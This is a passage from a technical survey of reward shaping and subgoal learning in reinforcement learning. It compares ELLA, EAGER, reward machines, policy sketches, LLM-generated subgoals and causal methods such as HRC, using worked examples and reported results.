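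ELLA meets the corresponding condition for successful episodes. It adds up the bonuses it actually gave during the episode and then subtracts them. Suppose it gave 0.25 for the blue ball at step 10, but instead decided what to subtract by checking relevance again at the end of the episode. If the classifier no longer labeled the ball relevant, the agent would keep the 0.25 even though it had succeeded.

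The changes can still disturb learning between episodes. PPO compares the agent's rewards with estimates learned from earlier episodes. When the blue ball stops earning a bonus, the old estimates are too high, so actions that lead to the ball look worse than they are until PPO corrects the estimates. ELLA updates its classifier slowly, which may help limit this problem.

Neutralisation also weakens the feedback loop in which a mistaken bonus generates evidence that seems to support it. At first, the agent may visit the blue ball often because it keeps the bonus whenever it fails. As the agent succeeds more often, it keeps the bonus less often, while the detour still delays its success. The incentive to visit the ball therefore fades even if the classifier remains wrong.

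Learning the potential itself is riskier. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which takes any added reward and, while the agent trains, learns from it a potential that depends on both state and action. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong because the potential does not stay at zero. Its current value shifts the estimated value of each action by a different amount, so the agent may choose the wrong action. They derived a correction that keeps the best policy the same, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

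Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the task's reward. It biases the agent's choice of action towards the advice at first and gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

The same idea would suit ELLA. Reducing λ to zero late in training would leave the agent with only the task's own reward, even if success is uncertain or the relevance estimates are wrong. But the designer would have to choose when to start reducing λ. If λ reached zero before the agent could complete the task, the agent would again be learning from almost no reward.

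### Learning how much each bonus should count

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the task's own reward determine the size of each bonus. The agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f is a bonus that someone has supplied, and z is a learned weight for taking action a in state s. A weight of 1 leaves the bonus as it is, 0 removes it, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty.

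This creates two linked learning problems, a setup called bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent adjusts its policy to earn more of the combined reward. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward. The hard part is working out how a small change in a weight will affect the policy.

One of their methods looks at a single policy update. Let u be the direction in which rewarding a particular action moves the policy's parameters, and let v be the direction that would increase the true return after that update. In the simplest case, with one action and one immediate bonus, the effect of raising the weight is approximately

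change in true return per unit of weight = α · f · (u · v)

where α is the size of the learning step. The product u · v is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict. A positive bonus therefore gets a larger weight if it pushes the policy in a direction that also improves the task's own return. A second method also tracks how earlier weights affected the current policy, and a third gives the weights to the policy as an input, which makes their effect easier to calculate.

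Hu and colleagues tested these methods on cart-pole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful bonus of 0.1 rewarded pushes in the direction that straightens the pole. In the version with separate left and right actions, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, while agents with the bonus came close to 200. In the version with continuously variable force, two of the methods raised the average weight from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

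They then replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Adding the penalty directly kept performance low throughout training, as did using it through DPBA. With continuous force, two of the learned-weight methods recovered to around 180 steps, close to plain PPO's result without the penalty, and the third reached 130. The weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for straightening the pole. When the researchers restarted training with these weights, agents learned faster and ended up performing better than plain PPO.

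This test is less demanding than it may appear, because a signal that is always wrong contains the same information as one that is always right, and reversing its sign recovers it. The test with random bonuses between −1 and 1 is closer to the case of an irrelevant subgoal, which offers no such information. Learned weights beat the other ways of using the random bonuses, but their best results were about 170 steps with continuous force and 150 with separate actions. Plain PPO did better without any bonus, so learning to ignore a useless signal evidently reduced performance.

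Hu and colleagues also tested a bonus that helped when the pole leaned right and hurt when it leaned left. Their methods did best here because they could weight the bonus differently in different states, while a single weight for the whole task could not correct it for both directions. When the bonus was uniformly good or bad, however, the single-weight method learned better and faster than the more flexible ones. For a system with a list of subgoals, one weight for each pair of task and subgoal might be a reasonable compromise.

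The approach also worked when a bonus conflicted with the task in a less obvious way. In five simulated robot tasks, the bonus favoured using little force at the joints. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, two of the methods first reduced the force, then increased it again, and ended with far more true reward than the alternatives.

A learned weight measures something different from relevance. If the agent already takes a necessary step in every episode, such as leaving the starting tile, u is close to zero for that step, so its weight changes little. ELLA's classifier would still label the step relevant.

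Learning the weights does not help the agent succeed for the first time. Until the agent first opens the door, v is zero and the weights do not change. Cart-pole avoids this problem because the pole falls in the first few episodes, and the upper level can learn from each fall. In a locked-door task, the system would have to rely on its starting weights for much longer.

### Later work on learned rewards

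Hu and colleagues' method requires someone to supply a bonus worth adjusting. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) removes this requirement. In its system, ROSA, one agent learns the task and a second learns which states deserve extra reward and how much to give. The two learn at the same time, whereas Hu and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and the weights. Because the second agent starts from nothing, it can give poor rewards that hinder the first before it has learned what helps.

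The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Gupta and colleagues that learns the whole reward function, combining a designer's suggestions with the task's own reward. They also found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem, which covers the best policy but not how long an agent takes to find it. A potential that leads towards a dead end leaves the best policy unchanged but can waste most of the training.

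Researchers have since applied the two-level approach to language models. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) starts from a reward for a complete answer and estimates how much each token, or piece of text, contributed to it. The system then uses a weighted combination of these estimates to reward each token. It chooses the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one. The system doesn't have to calculate how the weights influence the policy through training, but it does have to train a model to evaluate each set of weights.

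*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers both reward shaping and the fine-tuning of language models. It notes that the upper level has a clear objective only if, for any given added reward, the lower level has a single best policy or all its best policies earn the same true return. If an added reward made the slightly worse policy B exactly as attractive as policy A, the agent could settle on either one, and that reward would have no single true return.

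## Learned relevance compared with written decompositions

A designer who knows which steps a task requires can write them down. The agent then has the right subgoals in the right order from the first episode, and anyone can read the plan and correct it. But someone has to do this for every task, and a mistake in the plan may persist throughout training. Existing methods differ widely in how much a person has to write.

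### Policy sketches

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, required only an ordered list of named subtasks for each task. In their crafting game, the sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed" and the sketch for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench". The agent has no description of wood, no way to detect that it has collected wood, and no bonus for collecting it.

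The method trains a separate small network, called a subpolicy, for each name and runs the subpolicies in the order of the sketch. Each subpolicy has a "stop" action that hands control to the next one. Since "get wood" occurs in several tasks, its subpolicy earns reward in all of them only if it fetches wood, which they all need. Training starts with the shortest sketches, because an untrained agent would almost never complete the longest tasks by chance.

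After training, the agent completed crafting tasks 89% of the time. Three other methods, including a single network that received the whole sketch as input, reached between 44% and 49%. The gain therefore came from sharing subpolicies between tasks, not just from access to the sketch.

Andreas and colleagues also held back two tasks during training. When they supplied the sketches for these tasks, the agent completed them 77% of the time without further training. When they withheld the sketches and let the agent learn by trial and error which subpolicies to run, it reached 76%. This is close to a direct comparison of written and learned decompositions, and the final results were almost the same, although the agent needed more training without the sketches. Both results relied on subpolicies learned from written sketches of other tasks.

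### Reward machines

A sketch forces one order on the agent even if several would work. To make a bridge, the agent needs iron and wood, but it can collect them in either order. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let the designer write such alternatives as a finite automaton, a small diagram of states with transitions between them. If u is the machine's current state and σ is the set of events that have just occurred, then

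next state = δ_u(u, σ)
reward = δ_r(u, σ)

The designer writes both functions, along with a program that reports which events have occurred. That program does the work of a completion detector. One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | reach a coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
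| No coffee | break a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | reach the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | break a decoration | End | 0 |

The written machine lets a learning algorithm learn more from each step. If the robot walks to the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm records only that this earned no reward. With the machine, the algorithm can also calculate what the same step would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee, and learn from that too. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two markers. Trained this way, the robot completed about nine laps per episode, while a standard agent did no better than random after 30 million steps.

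They also tried training a separate skill for each transition of the machine. The separate skills often learned faster at first but ended with worse policies, because each skill is trained to reach the next subgoal as soon as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. The running robot passed each marker at full speed, had to brake before turning back, and completed only about six laps. In the coffee task, the agent heads for the nearest coffee machine even if another one makes the whole trip shorter. The subgoals were correct in both tasks, so the problem was pursuing each one separately. Separate skills worked best when the robot only had to run past a row of markers in one direction, because rushing to the next marker did no harm there.

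Shaping can also go wrong with a correct machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated a potential from the machine, which sped up learning in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous states. All end states must have a potential of zero, so in the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the robot receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 when it breaks a decoration. The shaping rewards in a successful episode have the same discounted total as those in a failed one, so the best policy doesn't change. Early in training, however, the robot may favor breaking a decoration because the reward arrives at once.

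### When intermediate rewards lead to a longer path

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives a theoretical account of how intermediate rewards speed up learning and what drawbacks they have. It measures learning time in sweeps of value iteration, a procedure that recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states it leads to. With a reward only at the goal, information about that reward spreads back one step per sweep. In a corridor 60 steps long, the starting tile would have no value until the 60th sweep. If every 15th step also brought a reward, 15 sweeps would be enough to point the agent forwards from every tile.

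The analysis assumes that the agent can reach each subgoal only once per episode. Intermediate rewards reduce the computation needed to find a path to the goal, whether there is one path or several, but if there are several, the agent may not find the shortest. With a reward only at the goal, the agent does find the shortest path, but this takes much more computation.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. One route takes 10 steps and has no subgoals, while another takes 16 steps and has a bonus of 0.25 at step 4. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. The long route is worth 0.99¹⁶ + 0.25 × 0.99⁴ = 1.09, so the agent prefers it. ELLA avoids this error by subtracting the bonus after a success, which reduces the long route's value to 0.85. The bonus may still lead the agent to discover the long route first, and the agent must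 then explore further to find the short one.

### HAL, which learns the plan but not the instructions

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a list of possible instructions and had the agent learn which ones to use and in what order. In their system, HAL, a high-level policy picks an instruction about how objects should be arranged, and a low-level policy spends five steps trying to carry it out before the high-level policy picks again. The high-level policy learns only from the reward for the whole task, such as sorting objects around a central one.

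Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy first, using failures as well as successes. For example, if the policy fails to carry out its instruction but leaves a cyan ball behind a green sphere, the system stores the episode again with an instruction that describes this result, so the failed attempt serves as a successful example of a different instruction. This requires one program that describes a scene in words and another that checks whether an instruction has been satisfied.

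HAL solved all three of the standard tasks, while a standard agent with a single policy solved two and two earlier two-level learning methods solved none. HAL's low-level policy completed an average of 21.5 instructions per episode when it received them as sentences, but only 6.3 when it received them in a code that preserved all the information but not the sentence structure. ELLA's relevance classifier also takes its tasks and subgoals as text, which may similarly help it handle new combinations of familiar words.

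Jiang and colleagues also tested HAL on the crafting game, where it learned from fewer steps than policy sketches did. But HAL received a reward for completing each subtask and the sketches provided no such reward, so the comparison doesn't show that learning the order is better than writing it.

HAL still needs a strict decomposition because its high-level policy can act only through the 80 instructions on its list, or 240 in the more varied scenes. In ELLA, a missing subgoal only means that the agent doesn't get a bonus.

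### Automata learned during training

The agent can also learn the automaton from its own episodes. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ISA. The designer still supplies the list of events and a way to detect them. ISA records the sequence of events in each episode and searches for the automaton with the fewest states that classifies every recorded sequence correctly. Successful episodes must end in an accepting state and failed ones in a rejecting state. The agent trains with this automaton until an episode contradicts it, and ISA then searches for a new one.

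Suppose the coffee robot happens to have coffee the first time it reaches the office. An automaton with a single transition, "reach the office", can explain its success. Later the robot reaches the office without coffee, and the task does not end. This contradicts the automaton, so ISA adds a state for carrying coffee. Unlike ELLA's lists, the new automaton includes the order of the subgoals, and ISA used an unsuccessful attempt to learn it.

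In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group tested ISA in several grid worlds and a world with continuous states. Its agents eventually earned an average reward comparable to that of agents with handwritten automata. The main advantage of a handwritten automaton comes before the agent's first success. Until then, an automaton with no route to the accepting state fits everything the agent has seen, so ISA cannot yet provide a goal to aim for.

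Searching for the smallest automaton can also leave out useful steps, because the automaton only has to separate successes from failures. In the green-door task, if "the green door opens" is one of the events, a single transition with that label is enough. It fits every episode, because the agent cannot open the locked door without the key. Picking up the key would therefore never become a subgoal, although it is the step for which the agent most needs a reward.

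### EAGER, which turns the instruction into questions

Carta and colleagues object that ELLA still depends on an expert to choose the kind of subgoal in its candidate set, such as "go to" or "pick up". Their method, EAGER, hides words in the instruction and rewards the agent when a network can fill them in from the episode so far. Each hidden word makes one question, and "Put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four. At every step, the network answers each open question with a word or "no answer", and a correct answer closes the question.

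As in ELLA, the system subtracts the bonuses after a success. Without this step, the agent learned faster at first on PutNext-Local, Carta and colleagues' one-room version of the task, but its performance then levelled off lower than with the subtraction. The limit on the bonus has the same form as ELLA's, but uses the number of questions instead of the number of candidates. With the figures used earlier for PutNext-Room, replacing 36 candidates with four questions raises the limit from about 0.015 to about 0.14. Fewer subgoals therefore allow much larger bonuses without any assumption about how quickly the agent can finish.

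A competent bot's episodes alone were too narrow to train the network well. While the agent was still clumsy, the network gave "no answer" too often, and the agent earned no bonus. Carta and colleagues therefore made the bot act randomly some of the time in 55% of the episodes and kept only the successes. They also paired some episodes with questions about a different task, so that the network would learn when to give no answer. Both the "no answer" option and the scaling by confidence sped up learning.

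The network doesn't have to be very accurate. Agents learned at about the same speed with any version that answered more than 56% of the test questions correctly. A version trained on Sequence tasks answered 67% of questions correctly on instructions it had not seen in training, compared with 74% on familiar ones.

The network is not penalised for wrong answers, which may be a weakness. On PutNext-Local, once it started to answer, it needed an average of 4.4 attempts to get the first adjective right, but only 1.3 for the last noun. With six colours to choose from, some of the correct answers may have been lucky. Carta and colleagues checked a hundred episodes and found no correct guesses at the start, but this does not rule out lucky answers later.

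#### How EAGER compares with ELLA

In Carta and colleagues' 2022 experiments, EAGER did better than ELLA on PutNext and, late in training, on Sequence. It also had a small lead on Unlock, even though the network's training data contained no Unlock episodes. The network had to apply what it had learned from other tasks, including opening doors that were not locked.

Carta and colleagues also say that EAGER needs fewer demonstrations than ELLA, 7,500 per task against 15,000, but they used 7,500 for each of four tasks, or 30,000 in total. ELLA's demonstrations show simple subgoals, such as going to a ball, and Mirchandani and colleagues found that 2,000 were enough. EAGER's include complete solutions to PutNext and Sequence tasks, so collecting them requires a program or person that can already solve tasks of that difficulty.

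Such demonstrations are not enough to train the agent directly. When Carta and colleagues trained an agent to imitate them, it failed every PutNext-Local task. They also cite earlier work in which imitation required at least 244,000 demonstrations. Recognising a good attempt evidently takes much less data than producing one. They list the need for demonstrations as a limitation and suggest that future versions could learn to answer questions during training.

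The objection to ELLA is fair, but EAGER depends instead on how the instruction is worded. A designer who knows that locked doors need keys can add "pick up" subgoals to ELLA's candidates, whereas EAGER has no question about the key unless someone rewrites the instruction to mention it.

### Who has to supply what

| Method | Candidates | Detector | Relevance | Order | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
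| Policy sketches | designer | none; each subpolicy learns when to stop | designer | designer | none |
| Reward machines | designer | designer | designer | designer, with alternatives | optional, calculated from the machine |
| HAL | designer | designer | learned | learned | for the low-level policy only, from the detector |
| ISA | designer | designer | learned | learned | optional, calculated from the automaton |
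| ELLA | designer | trained on bot episodes | learned | none | size set by designer |
| EAGER | words of the instruction | trained on bot episodes | taken from the instruction | none | confidence, times a size set by designer |
| Web agents with Gemini's subgoals | language model | language model | language model | language model | learned estimate of progress, scaled by designer |

ELLA mainly saves people the work of specifying which subgoals belong to which task. In BabyAI, this saves less work than the number of instructions suggests, because a program generates the instructions from templates. The rule "go to both objects that the instruction names" covers all 306 instructions in PutNext-Room. In the oracle experiment, correct answers of this kind did only slightly better than ELLA's classifier. ELLA would save more work with instructions from real users, which follow no template. But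 users may rarely repeat an instruction, and ELLA's lists of subgoals become reliable only after several successes at the same instruction.

The strongest reason to write the decomposition is that it helps the agent before its first success. The comparisons that favour learning, such as the 76% against 77% with sketches and ISA's results against handwritten automata, mostly concern performance after training, when a written plan helps least. If an agent would otherwise need millions of episodes to succeed once, a rough plan could help more than a very good method of learning relevance.

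The consequences of a mistake depend on how the system uses the plan. A reward machine defines the task's reward, so a wrong transition can change what counts as success. A wrong sketch makes the agent run an unsuitable subpolicy in every attempt. ELLA keeps the task's own reward and never forces the agent to pursue a subgoal, so a wrong relevance estimate mainly slows training. However, a designer can read and correct a reward machine before training starts, but can list the subgoals that ELLA's classifier accepts only after some training.

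### When a language model writes the decomposition

A language model can easily write an ordered list of subgoals for each new task, which makes the case against written decompositions much weaker. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes these lists for web tasks from the instruction, the current page and two examples for each type of site. It also checks recorded attempts to see which subgoals the agent reached.

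A second model, the potential critic, learns from these checks to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training labels rise steadily between subgoals. Suppose a successful attempt takes nine steps and reaches the first two of its three subgoals at steps 2 and 4. The label is 0.17 at step 1, halfway to the first subgoal. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt, even if the agent reaches the third subgoal sooner, so the label at step 7 is 0.87. During training, the agent receives

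r + α · [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is the task's reward, P is the estimated progress and α sets the size of the bonus.

The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and it succeeded on 43.0% of 165 test tasks. The same model trained with WebRL, an earlier method without subgoals, succeeded on 35.1%. Without the potential critic, success levelled off at about 35%, so the progress reward seems to account for most of the gain. Success rose from 43% to 57% on GitLab, a site for managing code, but stayed at 31% on map tasks.

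Gemini's subgoals worked better as a measure of progress than as a list of requirements. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal. The checker may have missed completed subgoals in some of the other 40%. A randomly chosen success had a larger share of completed subgoals than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. These attempts came from an agent that had already trained with such subgoals, so subgoal completion might be less closely related to success for other agents.

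Training also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck partway in about 21% of attempts, compared with 25% for WebRL and 33% for an agent trained only on demonstrations. But it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31% of attempts. This may be partly because training rewards successful endings heavily, which encourages the agent to finish before confirming the result. Writing subgoals makes the first useful event easier to reach, but if the agent never reaches the first subgoal, the reward is still sparse and the subgoals don't help.

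The critic learns its progress labels only from successful attempts, so it does not reward behaviour seen only in failures. However, it also cannot detect whether a written subgoal is just as common in failures as in successes. If Gemini included a harmless but useless step that most successful agents happened to complete, the critic would count it as progress.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong, whose MIRA system revises a language model's advice as the agent gains experience, add that advice to the estimated advantage of each action and leave the reward alone:

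adjusted advantage = η · A + ξ · U

Here A is the usual advantage, and U is higher when the action matches a useful stored episode. During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

The MIRA paper compares MIRA with two other methods on a version of DoorKey with distracting objects. LLM-RS, which turns a language model's plans into shaping rewards, learned faster than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return. LLM4Teach, which trains the agent to follow a language model's decisions, ended with about the same return as MIRA but made more than 500 queries, compared with about 30 for MIRA. The LLM-RS result is consistent with written advice helping most at the beginning and needing correction later. But LLM-RS also differs from MIRA in how the advice enters training, so fixed plans may not be the reason it fell behind.

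The choice of language model had a large effect. Gemma 3's advice to check the door after every pickup wasted many steps and led to poor results. GPT-o4-mini's suggested detours turned out to be useful later, and its agent reached the highest return. Newer models may give better advice, but it would have been hard to tell which suggestion would help before seeing the agent's results, because checking the door sounds more sensible than taking a detour.

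Neither experiment isolates the value of learning relevance. The web experiment compares Gemini's subgoals with no subgoals, and MIRA differs in several ways from the methods it is compared with. A more direct test would keep the candidate set, the detector and the bonus the same, and change only whether relevance comes from a language model, a classifier trained on the agent's episodes, or a language model's guess that the classifier then corrects. ELLA's oracle experiment nearly has this design, but it uses the true answers instead of a language model's.

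## When a subgoal accompanies success without causing it

A step that most successful agents happen to complete can look useful even if success does not depend on it. This spurious correlation can come from a common cause, chance, the current policy's tendencies, or the bonus itself.

The same cause can lead an agent both to reach a subgoal and to succeed at the task. Competent agents explore more of the map and also finish more tasks, so many things they pass on the way will be more common in successes than in failures.

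When there are few successes, an unrelated subgoal can occur in all of them by chance. A few more successes usually remove such subgoals from ELLA's lists.

The episodes contain only behavior that the policy produces. If the agent always picks up a key before it eats, no episode shows what happens when it eats without one.

The bonus can also strengthen a mistake, because the agent then reaches the rewarded subgoal in more of its successes.

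### A lamp that does nothing

Suppose a log contains 1,000 episodes from a world with a lamp that has no effect on success. Half the episodes come from a competent agent and half from a clumsy one, perhaps because the log covers both late and early training. The competent agent visits the lamp in 80% of its episodes and succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not it visits the lamp. For the clumsy agent, both figures are 20%.

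| Agent | Successes with a visit | Successes without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Clumsy | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Both together | 340 of 500 (68%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

The success gap is 36 points, although the lamp has no effect on success. The two agents would succeed 50% of the time whether an experimenter made them both visit the lamp in every episode or removed it.

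More episodes would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6 points with 1,000 episodes and about 0.6 points with 100,000, but the estimate is close to 36 points in both cases.

Comparing episodes within each level of competence gives the right answer. Weighted by each agent's share of the episodes, the gap is

0.5 · (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.5 · (0.2 − 0.2) = 0

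This requires a record of how competent the agent was. The stage of training could serve as a rough substitute, but an imperfect label removes only part of the error. If the label were right for 90% of episodes, a 17-point gap would remain within each labelled group.

ELLA's intersection rule would probably drop the lamp, which appears in 68% of successes and so has a 2% chance of surviving ten intersections. But if the bonus led both agents to visit the lamp in 95% of episodes, that chance would rise to 60%. The success gap would fall to zero, because a visit would no longer distinguish the competent agent from the clumsy one. If the competent agent learned to collect the bonus before the clumsy one did, the gap would persist or even grow for a while.

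### A key that seems to restore health

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) measured how an agent's habits can mislead a learning system. In their grid world, the agent loses health at every step and must eat to stay alive. It also collects keys to open chests, which give a reward. A button switches a lamp on and off, but this earns no reward.

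The system fits a linear model that predicts the next step's features from the current ones, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It treats the remaining large weights as causal links. In two of the three versions of the world, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so the system wrongly infers that having a key raises health. Noise in the display makes this worse. The agent sometimes sees food where there is none, so "food and at least one key" predicts a rise in health better than food alone.

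To expose the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one. Volodin and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding this kind of behavior. The first rewards the agent for breaking a chosen supposed link, for example by holding keys while its health is low. The second rewards it for setting a chosen feature to a chosen value. The third rewards it whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

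In the version with random layouts, ordinary play was enough to find the correct links. In the other two versions, agents that acted randomly or pursued the normal reward hardly ever produced data that revealed these links. Agents given any of the three special rewards did so more often. Rewarding wrong predictions worked best in the one fixed layout, because the system did not have to guess which link to test. The experiments measured whether the model was correct, not how much reward an agent would lose by wrongly believing that the key matters.

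Volodin and colleagues also explain when more data from the same policy cannot help. If the true model predicts everything perfectly, random play will eventually rule out the alternatives, but if there is noise, it may not. Suppose the true signal of a reward is wrong 1% of the time, while a misleading signal fails only on a route that requires ten correct choices in a row. Random play takes that route about once in 1,000 episodes, so the misleading signal is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. It fits the data better no matter how many random episodes the system collects. An agent that deliberately took the difficult route would immediately show that the misleading signal fails there.

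### HRC, which brings subgoals about on purpose

An intervention breaks the link between competence and visiting the lamp. If a coin flip decides whether the agent must visit the lamp, competent play is about equally common in both groups of episodes, so any remaining difference in success comes from the visit. This works even if the experimenter doesn't know what the common cause was.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) based a training method called HRC on this idea in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*. HRC represents subgoals as nodes in a graph and draws an arrow from one to another if the first helps make the second possible. An AND subgoal requires all the subgoals that point to it, as when a pickaxe needs both wood and stone. An OR subgoal requires only one of them, as in Xu and Fekri's river crossing, where either a board or a wheel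 is enough.

HRC begins by training the agent on every subgoal and keeps those the agent can learn without prerequisites, such as getting wood and getting stone. It then adds one subgoal the agent has mastered to a set that the agent will deliberately achieve. In a batch of episodes, the agent achieves the subgoals in this set in random order, acting randomly for a while after each one. HRC uses these episodes to estimate which new subgoals have become reachable, trains the agent on them, and picks the next subgoal for the set. The cycle ends when the final goal joins the set or no mastered subgoals are left to add.

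With only stone in the set, HRC would probably not discover the pickaxe, because the agent rarely has wood as well. After HRC adds wood, the agent often has both, and random crafting sometimes produces a pickaxe.

The order in which HRC picks subgoals determines how much effort it wastes. One of its rules picks the subgoal with the largest expected causal effect on the final goal:

E[X_n | do(X_g = 1)] − E[X_n | do(X_g = 0)]

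Here X_n is 1 if the agent has achieved the final goal by a set time and 0 otherwise, and X_g records the same for subgoal g. This is essentially the intervention effect defined at the start, but HRC estimates it with a learned causal model instead of running both kinds of episode. It sets X_g to 1 or 0 in the model, runs the model for 20 steps, and averages the outcome over several runs. The estimate can be wrong if the model is wrong, and the model has little data to learn from until the agent has explored part of the way to the goal.

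A subgoal may also have no effect by itself, as with stone when there is no wood. Another rule therefore estimates the effect of sets of subgoals, but even ten mastered subgoals form 1,023 non-empty sets.

Even the real interventions can change more than the intended subgoal, because the agent has to act to achieve it. For example, walking to the blue ball may also bring the agent to the door. Khorasani and colleagues treat achieving a subgoal as equivalent to setting its variable directly, which is more plausible for collecting stone than for reaching a place.

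### What choosing well saves

Khorasani and colleagues calculated how the number of steps of play needed for training grows with the number of subgoals, n. In a tree where each subgoal makes b others reachable, training takes at most on the order of b·log² n steps if HRC chooses subgoals by their causal effect, and at least on the order of b·n² if it chooses them at random.

For example, a tree with three branches at each node and seven levels has 1,093 subgoals, but only seven lie on the path to a goal at the bottom. A perfect rule would bring about only those seven. A random rule is equally likely to reach any of the 729 bottom subgoals first, so on average it goes through about half of them before it reaches the right one. The squares in the formulas come from each new cycle repeating the subgoals already in the set. The published proof for the random rule seems to undercount the ways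 it can reach the goal, but this symmetry argument gives the same bound for a goal at the bottom of the tree.

The guarantee is weaker in random graphs. If the chance of a link between two subgoals is c·log n/(n − 1), with c between 0 and 1, the training required is at most of order n^(4/3 + 2c/3)·log n for the targeted rules and at least of order n² for the random rule. The targeted rules' advantage is large when links are sparse and disappears as c approaches 1.

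These bounds assume that HRC identifies every newly reachable subgoal without error, can then train the agent to reach each one, and never estimates a causal effect of zero for a subgoal that leads to the final goal. They also assume that the expected number of steps is the same between any two consecutive subgoals.

HRC needs someone to supply the variables that define the subgoals, such as the number of stones the agent is carrying. Its theory also treats achievements as permanent. That suits a learned skill better than a BabyAI key, which the agent can drop on the way to the door.

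### Tests in a two-dimensional Minecraft

HRC builds on CDHRL, which Peng, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). CDHRL also alternates between learning a causal graph and training the agent to change the variables in it. For example, once the agent can make stone pickaxes, CDHRL varies how many the agent has and finds that pickaxes affect the agent's chance of getting iron ore. It then trains the agent to get iron ore and uses that skill to look for further effects. CDHRL intervenes on every variable the agent has learned to control, whereas HRC picks one at a time, based on how much it is likely to help reach the final goal.

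Peng and colleagues showed that deliberate interventions produce better graphs. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified Minecraft in which the agent earns a reward only for a diamond, CDHRL's graph was more accurate when the data came from trained subgoal policies than from random actions. CDHRL sometimes mistakenly linked sticks directly to iron ore, leaving out the stone pickaxe in between, but the graph still helped the agent explore.

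Khorasani and colleagues later compared the time each method took to reach 50% success in the same game.

| Method | Minutes to 50% success |
|---|---|
| HRC, choosing by causal effect | 33.7 |
| HRC, choosing at random | 38.1 |
| Two-level agent with useless subgoals removed by hand | 133.8 |
| HAC, which learns several levels of policy together | 185.5 |
| HER, which reuses failures as examples of other goals | 249.1 |
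| CDHRL | 352.3 |

Choosing by causal effect took only about 12% less time than choosing at random, a much smaller gain than one might expect from the formulas. The graph of this game may be too small for the choice to matter much. Most of HRC's advantage over CDHRL must come from other differences, including how it learns the graph. When Khorasani and colleagues kept the random choice and swapped only the graph-learning method, the agent learned faster with HRC's method than with CDHRL's.

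HRC's graphs had an average of 6.3 extra links and 6.0 missing ones, compared with 15.6 extra and 4.2 missing for the earlier method. Removing many false links seems worth losing a few true ones here, because HRC trains the agent on a subgoal only after the agent has mastered all of its supposed prerequisites, and each false link can delay that training.

The two-level agent's result suggests that a correct list of useful subgoals is not enough. This agent had no useless subgoals to discard, but it still took about four times as long as HRC, which also learns what each subgoal depends on. The comparison is not exact, since the agents differ in other ways. The ranking also depends on whether learning is measured in minutes or steps of play. When Peng and colleagues counted steps, CDHRL learned faster than both HAC and a similar agent with a hand-filtered list.

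Even with unlimited data, HRC cannot detect some true links. Suppose a tool needs both a handle and a blade, but the agent can make a blade only if it already has a handle. No episode contains a blade without a handle, so HRC cannot tell from the data that the tool needs the handle directly. This hardly matters for choosing subgoals, because the agent must get the handle anyway to make the blade.

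### Testing for common causes without intervening on each one

*D3HRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends CDHRL to actions with delayed effects and adds a test for spurious links. In one example, the agent's actions produce wood and stone, each three steps later. The amount of wood also persists from step to step, so an earlier amount of wood helps predict the amount of stone even though wood does not produce stone.

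The test checks whether a supposed cause X still helps predict an effect Y once the known direct causes of both, Z, are taken into account:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

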